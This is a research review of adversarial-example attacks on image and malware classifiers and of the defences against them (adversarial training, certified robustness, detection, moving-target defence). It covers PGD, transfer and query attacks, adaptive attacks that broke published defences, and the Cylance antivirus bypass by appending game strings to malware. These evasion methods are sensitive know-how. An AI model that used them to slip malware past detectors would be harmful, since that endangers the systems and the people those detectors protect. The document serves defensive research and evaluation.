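# Moving-target defence, adversarial training and detection as defences for machine-learning systems

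## Evasion attacks and what an attacker may know

An evasion attack deliberately alters the input to a trained machine-learning model, within set limits, so that the model puts it in the wrong class. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers showed such inputs for spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to make them for neural networks by following the gradient of an error function. Researchers have since developed three families of defence. Adversarial training trains the model on adversarial examples, detection tries to recognise and refuse them, and moving-target defence keeps changing which model answers. Supporters of each defence report good results, but these mean little unless the reader knows what the attacker in the test knew and was allowed to do.

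### Two cases and a definition

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trained a network that correctly classified 95% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added PixelDefend, a published defence that cleans up an image before classification. Then they altered the images, changing no colour value by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 steps out of 256. Accuracy fell to 9%, although the altered images look the same as the originals to a person.

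Cylance, an antivirus product built on machine learning, favoured files that resembled the video game Rocket League. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that appending strings of text copied from the game to a malicious program made Cylance classify it as harmless. The attack took little effort and no mathematics, and CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, pointed out that the attacker did not have to rewrite the malware. The success rate is disputed. SecurityWeek reported the researchers' figure as over 83% of 384 malicious files, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests.

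For images the definition is short. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an input and *y* its true label. A perturbation *d* makes *x* + *d* an adversarial example if

$$\|d\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+d) \neq y.$$

The norm ‖*d*‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value (the 0.031 above), the L2 norm is Euclidean distance, and L0 counts how many values changed. This kind of attack is untargeted because it succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

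A limit on size is a convenience, and its users know it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call it highly limited as a picture of real threats, but argue that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. For malware the limit hardly makes sense. What matters there is that the program still does its damage. Rashid and Such, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, represent a program *X* as a list of zeros and ones, each marking the absence or presence of a feature such as a permission or a system call. With *O* for the detector, 1 for "malware" and 0 for "benign", the attacker wants an *X′* such that

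$$O(X)=1,\quad O(X')=0,\quad \text{check}(X)=\text{check}(X'),$$

where *check* tests what the program does. Nothing here says the change must be small.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated limit. Measuring worst-case robustness would require finding the best possible *d* for every input, which nobody can compute for most models. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs it fails to break, so the figure they publish is an upper limit on the true one, and a weaker attack gives a higher figure. Malware studies tend to report the evasion rate, the share of attack attempts that the detector passes as benign. This rate also depends on which attempts the study counts.

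### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. Grey-box covers everything in between, and its meaning varies from study to study. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists one attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and another who has data resembling the training set. Rashid and Such assume a grey-box attacker who has the training data itself and knows what each feature means, but knows nothing about the models.

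A threat model must also state what the attacker knows about a defence's random choices. In the white-box setting that Athalye and colleagues use, the attacker knows the distribution from which the defence draws these choices, but does not see the draws. If a defence picks one of several models at random for each query, the attacker would have all the models and know the probability of each being picked, but not which one will answer a given query.

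### How the attacks work

With the weights in hand, the standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the benchmark. Written for the perturbation under the L-infinity norm, one step is

$$d_{k+1} = \operatorname{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(d_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+d_k,\, y)\big)\Big).$$

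Here *d*ₖ is the perturbation after *k* steps, θ denotes the model's weights, α is the step size, and *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's answer moves away from the true label *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each input value. The sign function keeps only the direction of that response, up or down. Proj brings the result back into the permitted range, which for this norm means clipping every entry to between −ε and +ε.

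If one colour value starts unchanged, with ε = 0.031 and α = 0.01, and the gradient stays positive, the first three steps bring the perturbation to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The fourth step would make it 0.04, but the projection cuts it back to 0.031. The attack updates every value in the image this way at the same time, often for hundreds of steps.

The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This claim is empirical and assumes that following the gradient leads to higher loss.

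Query attacks do not require access to the model's gradient. If the target returns a confidence score, the attacker can change the input slightly and estimate the gradient from the change in the score. If it returns only a label, the attacker can move the input along the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the label changes, and keep the steps that help. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Evading a malware detector requires a cruder method, because an attacker cannot add a fraction of a system call to a program. The attacker copies features from benign "donor" programs into the malicious one and queries the detector again, repeating this until the label changes or the queries run out.

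In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack such as PGD against it, and submits the result to the real system. For malware, the attacker must also undo any change that would break the program before submitting it. Rashid and Such's grey-box attacker trains substitutes on the leaked training data and needs no queries. Their black-box attacker first sends some files to the detector (a hundred or fewer can be enough) and trains on its outputs. Both rely on transferability, the degree to which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. NIST attributes transferability to partial overlap between the decision boundaries that separately trained models learn. Transfer attacks have worked on commercial products. For example, researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection by building a copy of its model.

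### Why the attack has to fit the defence

A defence that stops PGD may have made the model more robust, or it may have made the gradient useless to the attack while leaving adversarial examples close to the original inputs. PGD fails in both cases, so only an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can distinguish them.

The rule behind this dates from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The modern version lets the defender keep a key secret. Hiding the design as well helps a little, but relying on it is a mistake. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) acknowledges that an attacker who must first work out how a system functions has a harder job. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot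 extract it by querying. Fresh randomness is acceptable if its distribution is public, but a fixed vector added to every output is not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

One of those two conditions can hold without the other. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a defence that builds a key into each copy of a neural network. An attacker with access to one copy can still construct adversarial examples for it by observing inputs and outputs, but according to the paper, these examples will not transfer to a copy with a different key. This would protect the other customers, but not the one whose copy was attacked. Moving-target defence also relies on a secret, which is the model currently answering queries. That secret is easy to replace, but whether an attacker can infer it from queries has to be tested by experiment.

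Real attackers today seldom seem to be this well informed. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. Still, robustness against a white-box attacker carries over to weaker ones, while the reverse does not hold. An adaptive attack also need not be white-box, since someone who can only send queries may have read the paper that describes the defence. Athalye and colleagues would assume that any attacker knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They also refuse to count computing time as protection, so a defence that slows an attack from one second to ten has not increased robustness. Query limits are different because the defender can enforce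 them, and much of the case for moving-target defence depends on that difference.

The record since 2018 is the main reason to insist on all this. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for gradients that are missing, random or numerically useless to the attacker. Attacks designed for each of these seven defences broke six completely and one partially.

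Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, an operation with no usable gradient. An attack fitted to this defence ran the encoding unchanged when computing the model's answer and used a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. The version with adversarial training had a reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but examples transferred from another model cut it to 67%. This was an earlier warning sign, because an attacker who knows less about the model should not do better.

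| Defence | Robust accuracy its designers reported | Under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | 46% | 47% |

The fitted attacks in the table changed each colour value by at most 0.031. The random-resizing row uses ImageNet, a larger and harder image collection than the CIFAR-10 used in the other rows, so only changes within a row are meaningful. Adversarial training was the only defence that held, but at a level still too low to be safe, and adding thermometer encoding to it made it worse.

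Almost no designers of defences tested them against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, which came from the three main machine-learning conferences. The attacks reduced the accuracy of most to that of an undefended model. The designers of twelve accepted the result, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

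The attacks Tramèr and colleagues used against the thirteen defences were not new, and they were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had designed their attack to maximise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search might not have found a misclassification. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A defence that survives has therefore resisted only the attacks that particular people thought to try. They add that some of the underlying ideas may prove to have merit when properly tested.

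Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that even a version of PGD adapted to randomness had made defences that draw one model at random for each query look more robust than they were. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, noted that random answers let an attacker retry the same input. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* stated that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

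### Where the three families act

Moving-target defence, adversarial training and detection all defend against evasion, in which an attacker fools a trained model by manipulating its inputs. Poisoning training data and stealing a model for its own sake are separate problems. Copying a model matters here only when it helps an attacker fool the original.

Adversarial training tries to move the decision boundary so that no permitted change to an input carries it across. Its protection does not depend on a secret. Detection can leave the boundary unchanged and instead check each input for signs of tampering, or the stream of queries for signs that someone is searching for an adversarial example. The attacker must then fool the detector as well as the model. Moving-target defence changes which model, and therefore which boundary, is in use. Every model in the pool may have its own adversarial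 examples, but the defender hopes that an example found against one will fail against the next, or that the search will take longer than the model stays in use.

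## The case for adversarial training

A defence that relies on a secret fails once the attacker learns it. Supporters of adversarial training want a model whose robustness does not depend on secrecy. If the model makes fewer mistakes on inputs close to real ones, an attacker has fewer adversarial examples to find, even with access to the model's weights and a description of the defence. Mądry and colleagues acted on this view when they published their code and invited other researchers to attack their networks.

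### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on real data. Mądry and colleagues keep the average but replace each input with its worst permitted version:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d\in S} L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y)\Big].$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution that inputs *x* and labels *y* come from, 𝔼 is the average over it, and *S* is the set of permitted perturbations, such as those within an L-infinity limit of ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the model with its present weights, and the outer minimum is the training that adjusts those weights to reduce the loss the attack causes. The statistician Abraham Wald had already written about minimising the maximum risk in 1945.

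A model with a near-zero inner loss on every input would resist every permitted perturbation, whoever chose it and whatever they knew. In practice, training makes do with the worst perturbation that PGD finds. On CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, one training step in Mądry and colleagues' set-up runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their true labels, and give each image a random starting perturbation within the limit.
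2. Run seven PGD steps of size 2 against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, still with the true labels, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.
4. Throw the perturbed images away. When the same images come round again, PGD starts afresh against the changed weights.

PGD changes the input to raise the loss, and training then changes the weights to lower it. This could fail to lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that, for a smooth function, a weight update that lowers the loss at the exact worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during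 training.

The attack used to generate training examples has to be strong enough. A network trained on examples made with a single large gradient step learned to handle only those examples and remained vulnerable to PGD. The network also has to be large enough, because it must keep its decision boundary outside a box around each image, whereas ordinary training only requires it to classify the image itself correctly. Small networks trained on PGD examples assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify unaltered images well with ordinary training.

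Newer methods keep this loop and add to it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten PGD steps, hundreds of millions of synthetic images, and the TRADES loss, which balances performance on clean and attacked images. This kind of training takes several times more compute than ordinary training, and the models usually lose some clean accuracy.

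### Why accuracy falls but seldom reaches zero

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. A single gradient step cut this to 56.1%, seven PGD steps to 50.0% and twenty to 45.8%. Attacks made without access to the network's weights were less effective, which was not the case for thermometer encoding. Seven-step examples made on an independently trained copy of the network left accuracy at 64.2%, and those made on an undefended network left it at 86.0%.

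The result has also lasted. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists the published version of this defence at 44.04% accuracy under much newer attacks. An undefended network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag, who broke a rival defence, call adversarial training the strongest empirical defence to have held up over time.

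Let *r*(*x*) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify *x*, with *r*(*x*) = 0 if the model is already wrong. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs for which *r*(*x*) is larger than ε. In an undefended network, nearly every test image has an adversarial example within 8/255, and PGD finds it. Adversarial training raises *r*(*x*) above 8/255 for many images. Those images have no adversarial example within the limit, so no attack within it can succeed on them, however much the attacker knows.

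Adversarial training does not protect every image. It minimises an average loss, which can fall while some inputs remain vulnerable. The network also has limited capacity, and the test images differ from those it trained on. Of every 100 test images in Mądry and colleagues' experiment, the network misclassified about 13 without any attack and another 41 under the PGD attack, and classified the remaining 46 correctly even under attack. Some of the 46 may have had an adversarial example that PGD missed, but later attacks have not found many.

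By contrast, defences that merely make the gradient hard to use can lose most of their accuracy under attack. One such defence on RobustBench, k-Winners-Take-All, has 79.28% clean accuracy. AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard test, reduced this to 18.50%, and further general-purpose attacks, including 30 restarts of one that uses no gradients, reduced it to 7.40%. On a different network with the same defence, an attack tailored to the defence reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Several other RobustBench entries, some with over 90% clean accuracy, have robust accuracies below 1%.

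"Seldom to zero" holds only if ε, the limit on how far an attacker may change each colour value, is small enough. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each value by more than half its range can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

### Current scores on public leaderboards

AutoAttack runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, one searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and one uses only the model's outputs. This mix matters because a model trained to resist PGD may still fall to other attacks, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-tested models from the leaderboard on 1,000 ImageNet images at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Eleven of them kept between 38.8% and 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack.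 Their accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under PGD alone, even with 100 steps.

AutoAttack is still a fixed test, and a defence can do well on it for the wrong reasons. *RobustBench* therefore invites outside researchers to run adaptive attacks too. One such attack decided first place on CIFAR-10 as of April 2026. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, had raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that took the add-on into account lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified model, which therefore ranked first.

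*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a MeanSparse model as the leader on ImageNet, with 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That figure is probably a little high, because a tailored attack cut the robust accuracy of another MeanSparse model, listed on RobustBench for CIFAR-100 (a 100-class image dataset), from 44.78% to 42.25%.

Two groups report better results from their own tests. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet, measured on 5,000 images. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind the field.

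| Dataset and limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' method (historical) | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues' best | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | Large vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
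| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | One-billion-parameter vision transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

The ImageNet limit is half the CIFAR-10 limit, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Even the best of these models fails on roughly a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under an attack that most people would not notice, which is a poor score for a security product. Supporters can fairly answer that the attacker in these tests knows all of the model's weights, and that an undefended model would get no images right under the same attack.

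### How far data and compute can push it

The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard rose by about 22 points from Mądry and colleagues' model to October 2020, and by about 8 more by 2024. Much of the later gain came from synthetic training images. When Wu and colleagues trained a transformer only on the real CIFAR-10 images, it kept 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training images were synthetic. Longer training also helped, but slowly. Making five times as many passes over the data raised their larger model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.17% to 74.97%.

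Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out where this leads. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. Then they fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it reads

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and *A*, *B*, α, β and *E* are constants that the fit supplies. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. *E* does not shrink, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. The formula had some practical value straight away, because it showed that the previous record-holder was too big for its data. A network with 79 million parameters beat that one, which had 267 million, by about one point on the same training compute.

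Reaching the level they estimate for humans would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This is hundreds of millions of times the computation their best model needed. The details of such a long extrapolation deserve little trust, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for scaling alone to be practical.

To investigate the predicted ceiling of 90%, three team members and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best model. By the study's criteria, 727 no longer matched their labels, because they had become unclear or now looked like a different object. Assuming people would classify all the remaining test images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked set is 90.46%, close to that ceiling. Without the 727 images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

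Three colleagues are a small sample, and the human figure rests on an assumption about images they never saw. Still, the finding affects how to interpret the leaderboard. The size limit is supposed to guarantee that an altered image keeps its meaning, but against a robust model on 32-by-32-pixel pictures, the attack sometimes succeeds by changing what the picture shows, and the benchmark counts this as the model's mistake.

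Wang and colleagues are more hopeful about scale. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet and on collections of up to about a billion web images. To save compute, they used small images and weak attacks for most of the training, then full-size images and three-step PGD for a short final stage. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 52.5% for their smallest run to 68.2% for a run with about 77 times the compute, and they saw no sign of a plateau. A bigger model helped little without more data. Going from the large to the huge transformer gained 0.2 points on the standard ImageNet training set and 2.2 points on a set about ten times larger.

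These results do not contradict the CIFAR-10 ceiling. The best ImageNet model is at 71%, well short of 90%, and a trend that looks linear so far could still flatten at higher accuracy. More scale will probably make models more robust on large images, but neither study provides evidence that it will make them fully robust.

### Attacks the training did not cover

The objective protects only against perturbations in *S*. Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations smaller than the trained radius did no more harm than those at the radius. For their network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after perturbations exceeded that radius.

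Changing the norm is a less obvious way to leave *S*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An L-infinity limit of 4/255 lets the attacker change all of them, but none by more than 1.6% of its range. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all changes, and Wang and colleagues use a limit of 75, enough to switch 75 values from one extreme to the other. L-infinity training includes small changes spread across the image but no such large changes to a few values. The table shows how four models trained only against L-infinity attacks performed on all three norms in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

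| Model | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' largest | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

On CIFAR-10, *Auto-ART* (2026) puts the worst-case gap across norms at 23.5 points, averaged over ten models from the leaderboard.

Supporters have two replies. One is to enlarge *S*. If *S*₁, …, *S*ₘ are the sets for several kinds of perturbation, the inner problem becomes

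$$\max_{i}\;\max_{d\in S_i} L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y),$$

so that each training step attacks the input in every permitted way and learns from the most damaging result. This fits the original theory well. Mądry and colleagues already described training against several attackers as a more thorough approximation of the inner maximum. There are cheaper variants, such as SNAP, which adds specially shaped noise to ordinary L-infinity training and, according to Dbouk and Shanbhag, improves robustness to several perturbation types together.

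The other reply is that better models also generalise further to attacks they weren't trained on. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes to the architecture and training scheme helped against the L-infinity attacks used in training, and helped even more against unseen L1 and L2 attacks. The table partly supports this, since the largest model loses almost nothing under L2 but still loses 24 points under L1. Both replies, however, concern changes measurable with a norm, and a defender who adds attack types to the list still has to think of them before the attacker does.

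Adversarial training is harder to apply to malware. The objective still makes sense if *S* contains every modified program that does the same damage as the original, but the PGD step no longer works as written because a program cannot gain a fraction of a feature. Removing a feature may also delete code the malware needs to work, and clipping feature values to a range will not detect this.

The defender can instead search as the attackers do, by copying features from benign programs, and train on whatever evades the detector. Such a search may miss the worst edit by a wide margin. Mądry and colleagues' evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum is a pattern in the losses on images, and it does not carry over to this kind of search. There may also be no natural limit ε on the size of an edit. The attackers who fooled Cylance appended text from a video game, and they could have appended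 more. There is no particular reason to expect a detector trained against added permissions or system calls to resist appended text. Adversarial training for malware is therefore possible, but the protection it offers is limited by the defender's list of edits and the search through them.

### Certified defences

The evidence that an adversarially trained model is robust consists of failed attacks. A certified defence instead provides a proof, for each input it covers, that no perturbation within a stated radius can change the model's answer. The share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and the proof covers is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

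RobustBench includes a small five-layer network from 2020 that keeps 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a proven minimum of 32.24% against any attack within that limit. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, so no future attack within the limit can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points. The trade-off is low accuracy on unaltered images, of which the network classifies only 44.73% correctly. An adversarially trained model with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack is very likely more robust, but nobody has proved it.

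One way to prove robustness is to limit how fast the network's output can change. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output never moves further than the input, measured by the L2 norm. If the winning class leads every other class by a margin *m*, any perturbation smaller than *m*/√2 leaves the winner in place, because the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times the size of the perturbation. This holds for every attack, including ones not yet invented. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of the input, which also gives a guarantee in the L2 norm. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that no certified defence had been feasible on ImageNet before randomised smoothing.

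A certificate, like the training objective, covers only a specified norm and radius, so it does not guarantee robustness to larger or different changes. Scale does not remove the difficulty either. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that 1-Lipschitz networks improve with more training data, including synthetic images, but that the gains eventually shrink unless the networks also grow.

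## The case for detecting hostile inputs

Adversarial training and certified defences try to make the model itself right more often, which means retraining it and usually losing some accuracy on clean inputs. Supporters of detection instead propose a separate component that refuses hostile inputs, so that the model's mistakes on them do no harm. The operator can add this component to a model already in service without changing the model's weights. Detection also looks easier than correct classification, because a detector only has to tell that someone altered a picture, not what the picture shows.

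*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines success for a detector that either labels an input or refuses to. The detector is robust on an input if it labels the unaltered version correctly and, for each altered version within the limit ε, either refuses or gives the correct label. Refusing an unaltered input counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that refused everything would score perfectly.

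### Testing one input at a time

Some detectors check whether an input is statistically odd. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe one by Feinman and colleagues that uses the network's last hidden layer, whose values summarise the input just before the network picks a class. It works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and store their summaries, class by class.
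2. Run the new input *x* through the network and note the label *t* that it receives.
3. Measure how densely the stored summaries for class *t* crowd around the summary of *x*:

$$K(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

4. Refuse *x* if *K*(*x*) falls below a threshold.

Here *h* gives the summary, *X*ₜ is the set of training images with label *t*, and σ sets how close a stored image must be to count as near. The idea is that an adversarial example labelled "dog" should lie far from the real dog images.

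Other detectors check whether the label is stable. Feinman and colleagues' second proposal uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. The detector runs the same input about 30 times with different parts switched off and adds up the variances of the class probabilities. The total is 0 if every run gives the same probabilities, and 0.5 if half the runs assign all the probability to one class and half to another. The detector rejects any input with a total above 0.02. On handwritten digits, this caught 96% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks, with a false positive rate below 1%. A cruder method blurs the image slightly before classifying it, in the hope that the wrong label will change.

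### Ten detectors against an attacker who knows them

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They considered three attackers. One did not know about the detector, one knew everything about it, and one knew how the defender had trained it but had to train a copy on separate data. The attack looked for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that produced a chosen wrong label, so a detector could be judged partly effective if it forced the attacker to make larger changes.

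For the white-box attacker, they added the detector to the objective:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_D(x')\big).$$

The term ℓ penalises *x*′ until the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and ℓ_D penalises *x*′ until the detector accepts it. The constant *c* weighs these two goals against the size of the change. When the detector was a neural network, Carlini and Wagner got the same effect by treating "hostile" as one more class in a merged classifier. If the highest ordinary class score is 8, a detector output of +0.5 gives the hostile class a score of 12, so the merged classifier labels the input hostile. An output of −0.5 gives the hostile class a score of 4, so the input keeps its ordinary label. An attack that gets the wanted label from the merged classifier has therefore fooled both the original classifier and the detector.

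Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against an attacker who did not know about them, because this attacker used a stronger method than the designers had. One detector, which reads the network's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger method, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of harmless images. Against the white-box attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

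| Detector | Dataset | Mean change that fools the model alone | Mean change that fools model and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network reading the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Density in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Label stability under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Second network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

A change of 3.81 to a handwritten digit starts to be visible. On CIFAR-10, people could not see the changes used against any of the detectors. The density test failed on CIFAR-10 even against an uninformed attacker, because the adversarial example had a higher density score than the original image four times out of five.

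One detector that worked on MNIST relied on a quirk of the dataset. The border of an MNIST image is almost always black, and attacks tend to lighten it slightly, which created the statistical difference the detector used to separate adversarial digits from natural ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

The detector based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, held up best. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples made with Carlini and Wagner's first joint objective. Had they stopped there, the defence would have looked fairly good. They then optimised for examples that many random versions of the network would mislabel at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this required changes about five times as large as before, though still invisible. An example that works whichever parts are switched off is nearly as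 hard to make as one that transfers to another model. Carlini and Wagner therefore considered randomness the most promising direction, provided that someone could stop adversarial examples from transferring. A detector could use disagreement among separately trained models in a similar way.

### Why detecting may be almost as hard as classifying

These failures could mean that the first detectors were poor and better ones would follow. Tramèr's theorem gives a reason to doubt it. From any detector that is robust out to a distance ε, he constructs a classifier that is just as robust out to ε/2:

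1. Give the input *z* to the detector. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of *z* for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.

Suppose the detector is robust on an image *x*, and an attacker moves *x* by at most ε/2 to produce *z*. If the detector accepts *z*, its label is correct, because *z* is well within ε of *x*. If it refuses, the search is sure to find something, because *x* itself lies within ε/2 of *z* and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input *x*′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

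$$d(x,x') \le d(x,z)+d(z,x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

So *x*′ is also within the distance at which any label the detector gives is correct. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore yields a classifier with at least 90% at 4/255. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The theorem places no limit on computing time. Nobody knows an efficient way to carry out the search in step 2 for a neural network, so the classifier works only in theory. A good practical detector could therefore exist even if good practical classifiers do not. Tramèr argues against this on empirical grounds. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and when he wrote, robust classifiers seemed to be limited by data, with no known way to turn extra computation into robustness.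 Later scaling results for adversarial training do not resolve the question, because those models used their extra computation during training, while Tramèr's classifier uses it when classifying an input.

The theorem is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. For example, one detector's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. This implies 75% for a classifier at 1.45, where the best one reached 30%. Another detector was reported to work on handwritten digits at a distance larger than the average gap between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change can often swap one digit for another.

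Some of these claims would still be records. A 2018 detector claimed robust accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 20/255, which implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255. The best figure in the section on adversarial training is 74.97%, at the smaller limit of 8/255. Either the 2018 work contained an unreported breakthrough in classification, or the attacks used to test the detector were too weak. Most of the 14 teams had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks.

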